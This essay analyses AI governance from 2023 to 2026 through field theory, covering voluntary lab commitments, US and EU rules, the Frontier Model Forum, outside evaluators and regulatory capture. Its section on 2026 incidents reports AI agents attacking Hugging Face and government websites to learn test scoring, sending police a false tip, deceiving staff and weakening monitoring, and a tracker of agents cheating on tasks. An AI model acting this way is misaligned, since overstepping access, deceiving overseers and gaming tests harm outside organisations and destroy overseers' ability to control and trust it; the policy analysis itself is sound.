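Governments responded to the 2023 alarm over AI with voluntary promises from the labs, an American executive order, new testing institutes and a European law. President Trump revoked the executive order in January 2025, and of the four, only the European law lets officials fine a lab today. California and New York have since passed milder laws. In 2026, after the labs' AI agents broke into other organisations' systems, the White House again relied mainly on voluntary promises.

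Fligstein and McAdam treat settlement as a matter of degree, and a crisis can push a settled field back towards disorder. A field is more settled the more its members agree about what is at stake, who holds which position and which rules apply. By the end of 2024, members of the AI policy field largely agreed about who held which position, but they have never agreed about the stakes or the rules.

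### The first settlement, 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft, promised the White House that they would let insiders and outsiders test their models before release, guard unreleased models against theft, share information about risks and develop ways to mark AI-generated content. Nine more companies joined over the following year. The companies had negotiated the terms, and nobody could penalise them for breaking their promises. The leading labs were already doing much of what they had promised.

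President Biden's Executive Order 14110 followed that October. It required any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations to notify the government and share its safety test results. No publicly known model had used that much computation at the time. Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a think tank that had received money from a major donor to AI safety, had helped to draft this requirement. The order also told agencies to protect privacy, workers and civil rights, so it gave something to AI ethics researchers too. AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* classifies the order as applying mainly to the government. The White House (2024) claimed the following July that agencies had finished every task on time.

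Two days after Biden signed the order, the British government opened its AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute to test such models. The British institute recruited from the labs and safety organisations, and its first chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, had publicly warned against a race to "God-like AI". But neither institute had a legal right to see a model, so both relied on agreements like those OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the American institute in August 2024.

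The European Union went further. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, had no rules for general-purpose models like the one behind ChatGPT. When the European Parliament tried to add some, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct without penalties instead, partly to protect the French start-up Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha. Under the compromise, every developer must document its models, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. Developers of the largest models, generally those trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations, must also test for serious risks, reduce them and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025.

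The first settlement considerably raised the labs' standing. Fligstein and McAdam call it "certification" when state officials validate an organisation and its claims, and they expect it to give incumbents allies in a crisis. The heads of the labs appeared before presidents and prime ministers as the people responsible for managing the danger. AI safety advocates also gained, because governments now accepted that the danger might be real and hired some of the people who had warned of it.

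### What came undone in 2025

Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, ending its reporting requirement. This was the easiest part of the settlement to undo, because a president can cancel another president's order with a signature. In February 2025 Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not work on bias. That June the United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center's name has since changed again, because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has told officials to say "super intelligence" instead.

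Both institutes continued to test models for dangers such as help with hacking or biological weapons. The reversal hurt AI ethics researchers more than AI safety researchers, because catastrophe is easier to treat as a national security concern than discrimination is. The reversal also showed how little independence the institutes have. According to ASPI's *Early Edition* (2026), which relies on anonymous sources quoted by the *Telegraph*, the American government ordered OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 to stop sharing models with the British institute, then restored its access within weeks.

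The administration and its allies also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) traces the effort:

- In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.
- In December Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state laws, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose laws were "onerous".
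- In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

None of this was a statute, and Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center argues that the president has no authority to eliminate state laws. The pressure sometimes worked anyway. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act with a weaker one before any court had ruled on lawsuits by the Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed that the largest developers publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The White House told the state Senate's majority leader in a letter that it considered the bill "unfixable", and the bill died, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).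 But Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although the technology industry had asked him to veto it.

California and New York also passed laws. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The New York legislature originally voted to ban the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill only after legislators agreed to drop that ban. Both states' laws are about disclosure, and neither lets the state block the release of a model because it is dangerous.

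### Were the incidents of 2026 a second shock?

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could hack. These agents are models that can use software and act on their own. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate with one another, and 684 attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and was not involved in the test. In *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety*, Graber (2026) calls it, to his knowledge, the first publicly documented case of AI systems attacking an outside organisation by themselves. The agents mainly sought information about how the test would be scored, and the attack did not improve their results.

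In September, Anthropic reported a fourth case in which one of its models had reached outside systems during a security test, and OpenAI's agents were found to have probed American and Australian government websites (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In October, Anthropic said its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. OpenAI reported that some of its agents had deceived staff and weakened the company's monitoring (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

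Fligstein and McAdam define a shock as something that threatens the incumbents' resources, legitimacy or allies. ChatGPT had mostly made the labs richer. The incidents damaged the labs' legitimacy, because their claim to be trusted with dangerous technology depended on being able to control it. The labs' resources were hardly affected, since investors paid a record sum for Anthropic's shares that November. The labs also kept their most important ally. Trump dismissed AI safety warnings as a "hoax" in September, and Republican senators blocked attempts to rush through two AI safety bills.

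The incidents were also less clearly external than most shocks because they came from the labs themselves, although the labs' product race is a proximate field for the officials and campaigners who argue over AI policy. It is fair to call the incidents a second shock to AI policy, but a weaker one than the theory associates with transformation.

In 2023 the labs ignored campaigners' calls for a pause, whereas in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown himself and OpenAI temporarily stopped training its most capable models. Officials also had actual incidents to investigate this time, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents and their safeguards. The White House acted faster too, obtaining a second set of voluntary promises about eleven weeks after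 the attack on Hugging Face. The first set had taken almost eight months from ChatGPT's release.

### The White House Accord

Trump had already softened his position before the attack. In June 2026 he signed an order on advanced AI that directed the government to work with companies to protect computer systems, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it, as Fortune (2026) reported. On 29 September he and executives from those three companies, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised four layers of control, which Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length:

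- internal controls that monitor models during training and use, including whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The design closely resembles the way public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal and external auditors and an audit committee. This fits Fligstein and McAdam's observation that the models for a settlement often come from a neighbouring field. But American law requires financial audits, and auditors follow common standards under a regulator. The Accord has no government-appointed auditor and no agreed method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm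 sells accredited assessments of this kind, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is reasonable because each company chooses and pays its own examiner.

*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This is fair, but the Accord is more specific than the promises of 2023 because it identifies who inside a company is responsible and now has deadlines. At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They will only "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the January date. The signatories also accepted that it "may make sense" to turn the Accord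 into law over time, which gives legislators a text to start from.

Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. In October the Force told companies to disclose incidents immediately. ASPI describes this as a requirement, while Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) says the Force "called on" companies to do so. The second description is safer, because neither source mentions a law or a penalty. A week later three federal agencies published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, such as limiting agents' access to networks and keeping monitoring systems out of their reach.

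### Rules with penalties

The European Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models in August 2026, coincidentally just after the attack on Hugging Face. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market. Models released before August 2025 have another year to comply. Most leading American labs had signed the code of practice on how to meet these duties, but Meta refused.

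American states have smaller penalties. SB 53 allows a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $90 million a day in the first half of 2026, so the maximum fine equals about 16 minutes of sales. A lab is more likely to worry about what a violation would do to its reputation, or about how prosecutors could use the information it has to disclose.

State officials have also used older laws. On 14 October eight attorneys general filed separate suits accusing OpenAI of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and Texas sued the company nine days later. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards, which goes further than any American AI safety law. The cases are undecided, and a court may be reluctant to grant Florida's request. Older laws can also discourage caution. Four customers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI,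 Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies violated antitrust law by agreeing to slow down.

One place's disclosure rules could help officials in another that has no such rules. Virginia's AI task force plans to ask companies for the confidential reports they give to New York's regulator and the European AI Office, according to Blank Rome's *The BR Privacy, Security & AI Download* (2026). The companies would have to agree to share them.

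### Washington and Beijing

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold regular talks about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. They could not agree on what to call the subject, so the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue", according to statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Before a further meeting in Shenzhen in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the talks should help the two countries share ways of testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

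Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed at Shenzhen that humans must always take part in military decisions involving AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. On the same trip, Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The dialogue therefore places no requirements on any lab. It could still matter in an emergency, since a government warned by the other side about a runaway agent is less likely to mistake it for a deliberate attack. Twenty other governments and the European Union went further on paper that September by adopting *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, according to Buza and Yönt Gökcen (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*.

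### Whom the rules burden and protect

The judgements in the second and third columns of the table are an interpretation.

| Rule | Main burden | Main beneficiaries | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitments, 2023 | Light, on the companies that signed | The companies' reputations, and the public if they kept their word | Never enforceable |
| Executive Order 14110 | Federal agencies and developers of the largest models | Officials, who would have received test results, and people exposed to biased systems | Revoked in January 2025 |
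| EU duties for general-purpose models | All developers, but much heavier for the largest | Copyright holders, companies that build on the models, the public | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The largest developers | The public and state officials, through disclosure | California's in force, New York's from January 2027 |
| White House Accord | The six signatories, partly on terms they set | The signatories, if it delays a law, and the public if the auditors are independent | First deadlines due |
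| US–China dialogue | Neither country's labs | Both governments, in an emergency | Talks under way |

In Proposition 14, Fligstein and McAdam predict that states will be the focus of action in crises. This was true of AI policy in 2023 and 2026. Safety advocates, the labs and their opponents all took their case to governments, and even Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for global rules in October 2026. But the proposition is easy to satisfy in a field that exists to influence governments. Academic machine learning is a better test, and the prediction did poorly there. When ChatGPT disrupted language research in 2022, researchers changed topics, took jobs in companies or adapted their methods, and few asked a government for help.

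The proposition is also little help in predicting which part of the state will matter. In the autumn of 2026 the White House was signing an agreement with the labs while the FTC investigated two of them, several states sued one, and the Justice Department looked for state laws to challenge. A lab's friends in the White House may therefore be unable to protect it from an attorney general in Texas.

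Their other prediction, in Proposition 16, is that when a state enforces a new agreement, it will usually be at the challengers' expense. The table seems to contradict this, because nearly every rule falls most heavily on the largest developers and exempts small ones. That weakens both the accusation that the labs wanted regulation to keep out competitors and one of the industry's arguments against state laws. Keith (2026) reports, in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, that Matt Schruers, head of a technology trade group, told a panel that inconsistent state rules are especially costly for small businesses. He may be right about age checks or chatbots, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not apply to small businesses.

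But a rule can burden incumbents and still leave them better off than the alternative. The challengers' most ambitious demand was that someone outside the labs should be able to stop a dangerous model. This demand failed in California in 2024 and in New York in 2025, and the Accord does not include it. The challengers did win disclosure, much of which the labs had already accepted voluntarily. The exception is the European Union, where the Commission can order a model off the market, though nobody yet knows whether it would do so to a leading American one. So the prediction is roughly right about the United States, though AI safety advocates lost less than the people concerned with discrimination, whose main federal gains disappeared in 2025.

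The incumbents are still trying to improve their terms. In October Anthropic circulated a draft federal bill that would have required registered outside evaluators to report imminent risks within 72 hours. According to Lau and colleagues' October roundup, the government could have asked a court to block a model only if a disaster was predictable and imminent and would cause $1 billion in losses or kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden SB 53. A federal power to block a model would be new, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft could make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is now. Anthropic promised to revise the section on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

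The November elections gave the challengers better prospects in Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities of 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The leading House bill is the FRONTIER Act, which covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The version that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July would have barred states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. After the elections, Trahan proposed making the federal rules a minimum and letting stronger state laws stand. Obernolte had not agreed by the end of November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

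Trahan's version would also require disclosure and audits when a lab uses AI to build new models with little human involvement. Anthropic, an incumbent, has told investors that its business depends on doing this. But the rule would not let anyone forbid the practice, and the bill would still need the signature of a president who has promised not to stifle the industry.

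## Whose interests do the industry's governance bodies serve?

Six of the largest AI companies run the industry's main safety body, the Frontier Model Forum. It has helped them share information about dangers and has paid for some outside research, but has asked little of them that they were not already doing. Outside evaluators are freer to criticise the labs, although most need a lab's permission for their most important work.

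Fligstein and McAdam would expect this of the Forum, since they think governance units generally protect the strongest incumbents. Goldstone and Useem reply that this may be true in authoritarian settings but should not be true in democratic ones, where the majority tries to use governance units to protect weaker members and the privileged try to take them over. They add that governance units have their own agendas and need a constant supply of money and staff, so the units do not exist merely because incumbents want them.

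Their main example of a body with its own agenda is the state, which Fligstein and McAdam leave out of their definition of a governance unit. A government's ability to defy the rich is little evidence that a trade association can do the same. But the rest of the objection suggests a useful test of who votes in a body and who pays for it.

### Who runs the Frontier Model Forum?

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Forum in July 2023, five days after their voluntary promises to the White House. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes Elon Musk's xAI as the only major frontier lab outside the Forum, presumably not counting Chinese labs.

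The Forum's *Membership* requires a company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. The company must also publicly acknowledge that such models pose risks, have a review process that could delay or suspend a release, and promise at least three years of financial support. Challengers such as universities and safety charities cannot meet the first condition, so they cannot join.

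They have no vote either. In *Our purpose*, the founding announcement, the companies said they would set up an advisory board with "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives" within months. In September 2024 the Forum's *Our mission* page still listed one as planned. By September 2026 the page mentioned only an executive director and a board of company representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, one from each company. Judging by their titles, most work on policy or public affairs, and none leads a safety research team.

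Members' fees fund the Forum, which had revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Both figures are a small fraction of what the super PAC Leading the Future spent on the 2026 elections. An organisation this small cannot test its members' models or check what they tell it.

The Forum describes itself as a nonprofit that does not lobby. In June 2026 its director testified to a House subcommittee about AI and cybersecurity (Meserole 2026, *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole*). Invited testimony does not count as lobbying under American law, but it is one way a governance unit can build the government connections that Fligstein and McAdam describe.

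### What has the Forum asked of its members?

Most of the Forum's publications describe good practice. It has published briefs on testing models for biological dangers, securing models against theft, and safety frameworks like Anthropic's. These briefs can help a new company or an official learn what is normal, but they follow the members' practice more than they change it. The Forum says its 2024 security brief shows how firms "currently approach" the subject, and Anthropic had published its own safety framework before the Forum wrote about how to design one. A member that ignored the advice would face no penalty.

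The strongest candidate for a new obligation is an agreement the members signed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) explains how it works. If one lab discovers a way to trick its model into helping with a biological weapon, it can tell the others, who may use the information only for purposes such as improving safeguards, testing models or detecting attacks. The agreement is voluntary, but competitors seldom share such information, and they worry that doing so could breach antitrust law. The Forum says that the agreement has led to "concrete safety and security improvements", but it gives no examples that an outsider could check.

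The Forum was founded to share information with governments, academics and civil society as well as among companies. In May 2026, more than a year after the agreement, only the six companies were taking part. *Frontier Model Forum*, a post on a marketing blog, claims that the three most prominent members began sharing intelligence in April 2026 about Chinese labs that copy their models. The source is weak, but if the claim is right, the companies have also used the arrangement to protect their products.

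The same brief advises governments to define reportable incidents narrowly, with help from the companies that must report them, and to set deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis. Narrow definitions make sense, since officials who receive thousands of trivial reports may miss the serious one. The advice on deadlines is harder to justify and more convenient for the companies, because a lab could file a short first report and correct it later. The Forum also warns against rules that would require companies to report information because they had shared it with each other. Such rules would probably make companies share less, but without them a lab could warn its rivals about a danger without telling the government.

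The AI Safety Fund, a $12 million programme that the four founding companies and several philanthropists set up in late 2023, has done more for outsiders. It awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measures how well a model can help solve practical problems in a virus laboratory. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test.

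The Meridian Institute, an independent organisation, originally ran the fund. After Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, the Forum took over, so the companies whose models the grantees study now oversee the body that manages the grants. The first round excluded unreleased models, according to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*. This was practical, because outsiders can seldom get access to unreleased models, but it left the study of those models to the labs. The fund's total is about a tenth of what philanthropists are thought to have given to AI safety in 2024.

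### After the incidents of 2026

In November 2026, four months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the Forum published a method for rating jailbreaks, techniques that get round a model's safeguards. *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* explains that assessors score how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the method to CVSS, the standard scale for the severity of software flaws. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and has not yet established whether different assessors give similar ratings.

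A common scale for judging jailbreaks would be useful, but it does not address the July incident, in which the agents attacked without anyone tricking them into it. The scale seems to owe more to a dispute in June, when Washington had Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 taken off the market after Amazon supposedly found a jailbreak. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* cited a report that Anthropic and the White House were working on common benchmarks for judging jailbreaks by the safeguards bypassed, the capabilities exposed and the practical consequences. For a lab, an agreed scale reduces the risk that an official will treat a minor flaw as an emergency.

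Three members then began planning a different body instead of strengthening the Forum. In July Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. The labs would fund it, but independent experts would hold a majority on its board. At first, labs would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release, but they could later be required to pass the body's tests to sell in the United States.

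By September the plan no longer included government supervision. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays a report that the three labs hoped to launch the body by early 2027, with no stated enforcement powers. It would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and approving auditors. Li Jia, in *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* ("Google, OpenAI and Anthropic advance AI safety organisation, launching as early as the end of this year"), adds that the labs had not decided who could join, and that some people in the industry feared it would shut competitors out of writing the standards. The chief executive of Cohere, a smaller AI company, called the project a "cartel", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

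### The Partnership on AI

Outsiders do have seats on an older body, the Partnership on AI, which Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft founded in 2016. Its members have included universities, news organisations and civil rights groups, and in 2017 it divided its board equally between companies and other organisations, including the American Civil Liberties Union. But a seat reserved for an independent voice can go to someone who later runs an incumbent. Dario Amodei was one of the directors from outside the companies while he worked at OpenAI, then still a nonprofit, and he went on to run Anthropic.

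The evidence on whether a board like this protects weaker groups, as Goldstone and Useem might expect, is discouraging. Access Now, a digital rights organisation, resigned in 2020, saying it had not found that the Partnership changed its corporate members' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically. One resignation does not prove that the Partnership failed, and large companies have supported some of its guidance, such as its advice on labelling AI-generated media. But its recommendations are voluntary, like the Forum's, so outsiders can influence its advice but cannot make a company follow it.

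### Evaluators and auditors

Outside evaluators could restrain the labs more than either body if they had the access they needed and could publish their findings. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests how well AI agents can carry out long tasks on their own. It relies on donations and has declined payment from labs for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It still needs a lab's permission to test a model before release. In August 2025, OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5. METR disclosed this and said its other reports had not needed such approval.

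ChinaTalk's podcast *Pacing the Frontier* refers to "METR's monopoly on trust". This monopoly gives METR some bargaining power, because a lab that dismissed it would struggle to find an equally credible replacement. But METR could also be drawn into the industry's own institutions. According to Li Jia, METR's founder, Beth Barnes, was on a list of possible scientific advisers to the labs' new authority, although the labs had not yet approached everyone on it.

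In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator inside the company could see unreleased models and how staff respond to warnings, which testing a finished product can't show. She would also see trade secrets, so she would almost certainly have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The promise will be worth much more if that agreement lets her publish conclusions the company dislikes and she keeps her access afterwards. The podcast's guests also discuss a kind of jury duty for AI researchers, which would presumably stop companies from choosing their own evaluators.

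Gray Swan, a start-up, tests models that are already public, so it needs no permission. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports in December 2026, and the company says it publishes every result. In one test, where agents could cheat to complete ordinary tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Gray Swan says it pays for the public tests itself and controls the findings. It developed 12 new benchmarks with Nvidia, yet an Nvidia model did worst at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material it read.

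The company is less independent than this suggests, however. Its co-founder Zico Kolter joined OpenAI's board in 2024 and became chair of its safety committee. Nothing indicates that this affected OpenAI's score. Keeping the test questions private helps stop labs from training their models on them, but it also makes the results harder for outsiders to check, which matters more when one of the company's founders helps govern a lab it evaluates.

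In 2025 California legislators proposed two bills that would give private auditors a more formal role. Under SB 813, private bodies approved by the state's attorney general would certify AI developers, who would get some protection from injury lawsuits in return. AB 1405 would create a state register of AI auditors and let people report misconduct. Registration could expose dishonest auditors, but companies would still pay the auditors who assess them.

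A more serious weakness of SB 813 is that developers could look for the most lenient certifier. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks that sold mortgage securities paid the agencies that rated them, and the agencies gave top ratings to many securities that later collapsed. Fligstein and McAdam count bond rating agencies among governance units.

| Outside check | Who pays | Who grants access | Who decides what to publish |
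|---|---|---|---|
| METR's tests before release | Donors | The lab | METR, within its agreement with the lab |
| Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI | Depends on each company's terms | The lab | Depends on each company's terms |
| Gray Swan's public tests | Gray Swan | Nobody, because the models are already public | Gray Swan |
| Auditors under the White House Accord | The lab | The lab | The lab, whose board receives the reports |
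| Certifiers under SB 813 | Probably the developer | The developer, in return for legal protection | Depends on the plan the attorney general approves |

The scope of an audit matters as much as who pays for it. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* explains that audits under an Illinois bill, SB 315, would test only whether a company follows its own safety framework, so a company with a weak framework could pass easily. Under a federal draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, government-licensed auditors would also judge whether the company's precautions were adequate, but the company would not have to act on their findings.

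### The regulatory-capture argument

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want and that it works mainly for their benefit. Critics of the labs apply a version of this to AI, which has four steps:

1. Officials know far less about advanced AI than the labs do, so they depend on the labs for information, staff and access.
2. The labs want rules that suit their businesses.
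3. Whoever supplies the expertise and the money gets a large say in the rules.
4. The resulting rules protect the labs from competitors or from stricter regulation.

The first premise is true in the United States. The government's testing centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The second premise is also true, but the labs do not all want the same rules. Amodei has argued for a federal agency that could block unsafe models, while Hassabis wanted an industry-funded body. Li Jia reports that a White House plan for a public-private regulator stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia opposed it.

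The third step is only a tendency. It describes the Forum well, but METR and Gray Swan have both published results that labs would have preferred not to see. The British testing institute's larger budget should also make it less dependent on the companies, though it too needs them to share their models.

The claim about competitors is the weakest part of the argument, because Hassabis's plan, like most of the rules adopted so far, would spare small companies. However, Hassabis said that being tested would be a "pretty nice, prestige kind of asset", which suggests that official approval could help the leading labs even if the rules didn't burden their rivals. There is better evidence that industry bodies can delay stricter regulation. According to Li Jia, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government would do more. A person who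 had worked with the Forum also told reporters that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by founding a new organisation.

Defenders of self-regulation reply that only the labs know enough. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the companies have technical knowledge that regulators and outsiders may lack, and that detailed rules could quickly become obsolete. This is a good reason to make the labs supply information and to hire people who have worked there, but it does not explain why the labs should choose their own examiners or decide what the public may read. The American aviation regulator relied on Boeing's engineers for much of the safety approval of the 737 MAX, and 346 people died in two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best, but the regulator needed enough experts of its own to notice what they had left out.

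### Self-regulation in other industries

The American chemical industry adopted a safety programme called Responsible Care in 1988, four years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In its early years the programme had no outside inspectors and no penalties. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger compared member companies' plants with similar plants outside the programme between 1988 and 2001. They estimated that membership raised pollution, weighted by toxicity, by about 16 percent but cut accidents by more than two-thirds. These estimates depend on how well the comparison accounted for differences between the companies that joined and those that did not.

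A plausible explanation is that an explosion kills a company's own workers and closes its plant, whereas pollution mostly harms people living nearby. AI companies similarly have their own reasons to share information about jailbreaks and theft. They have much less reason to delay a profitable model that might mainly harm other people.

The nuclear industry, which the Forum's brief mentions as a source of lessons, has a more successful record. American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. The institute inspects and grades every plant, and the grades affect what companies pay for insurance. But a government regulator also backs it. Managers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania dismissed years of the institute's criticism until the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant in 1987, after learning that operators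 had been sleeping on duty.

FINRA has similar backing, because American law generally requires stockbrokers to belong to it and a federal agency must approve its rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argued in July 2026 that how well a comparable body for AI worked would depend on its design. The body the labs were planning in September had no such backing, so a company that disliked its verdict could leave and keep selling its models.

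## What happens to safety research inside the leading labs?

The leading labs do a lot of safety research and put much of it to use, especially work that makes their models more reliable or easier to sell. They publish less on problems that could embarrass them or bring no commercial benefit. This looks like absorption, but it is hard to tell how much the companies steer safety researchers, since many chose the labs' favourite topics before any lab hired them.

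### Routes of absorption

Hiring is the most visible way safety research moves into the leading labs. A researcher who joins a lab gets computing power, colleagues working on the same problems and a chance to see her ideas in a widely used product, but the public loses an independent critic. Sam Bowman's alignment group at New York University ran from 2022 to 2024, and he now works at Anthropic. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) found surprisingly little co-authorship between leading AI companies and universities, although academics constantly move between the two. The labs therefore seem to acquire academic expertise mainly by hiring academics.

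Companies can also influence researchers who never work for them. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that technology companies are a major source of funding for research on their own products' effects, and that they control the data this research needs. Some labs also run fellowships. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an AI agent that automatically corrects faults in language models, such as sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Zhang was an Anthropic fellow and Benton worked for the company. A lab can shape a field this way without forbidding any topic, because young researchers tend to study topics that have funding.

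Labs also control access to their models and data. A lab can read users' conversations with its model, safety failure reports, fine-tuning data and internal test results, while outsiders usually get only the model's answers. According to Strauss and colleagues, academic partnerships with labs tend to restrict access tightly and require the company's approval before publication. Anthropic says in *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) that it uses open-weight models for all its fellows' projects, so even people in its own programme mostly experiment on other companies' models.

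Publication rules affect what the rest of the field can learn. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) gives several respectable reasons for a lab to keep safety research to itself. Publishing a defence can help attackers get round it, and a technique that makes a model safer may also make it more capable, which a company would not want its rivals to copy. Some researchers never write the paper. An outsider who notices a gap in a lab's publications can't tell whether one of these reasons explains it or whether the results were embarrassing.

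Work that improves a product attracts resources without anyone planning it, because its results show up in sales and user ratings and managers can easily justify giving it more staff. Learning from human feedback, an idea from alignment research, grew a great deal this way.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. A video game comes with a score, but nobody knows how to write a formula that rewards a robot for cleaning a table well. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, linked this difficulty to concerns that AI systems might pursue aims that conflict with human values. Their solution, which later became part of the method behind ChatGPT, was to let the system learn the reward from people's choices:

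1. The system acts, and the researchers record clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long.
2. A person compares two clips and picks the better one, calls them equal or says that she can't compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict these choices.
4. The system learns to behave in ways that the reward model scores highly, which produces new clips for people to compare.

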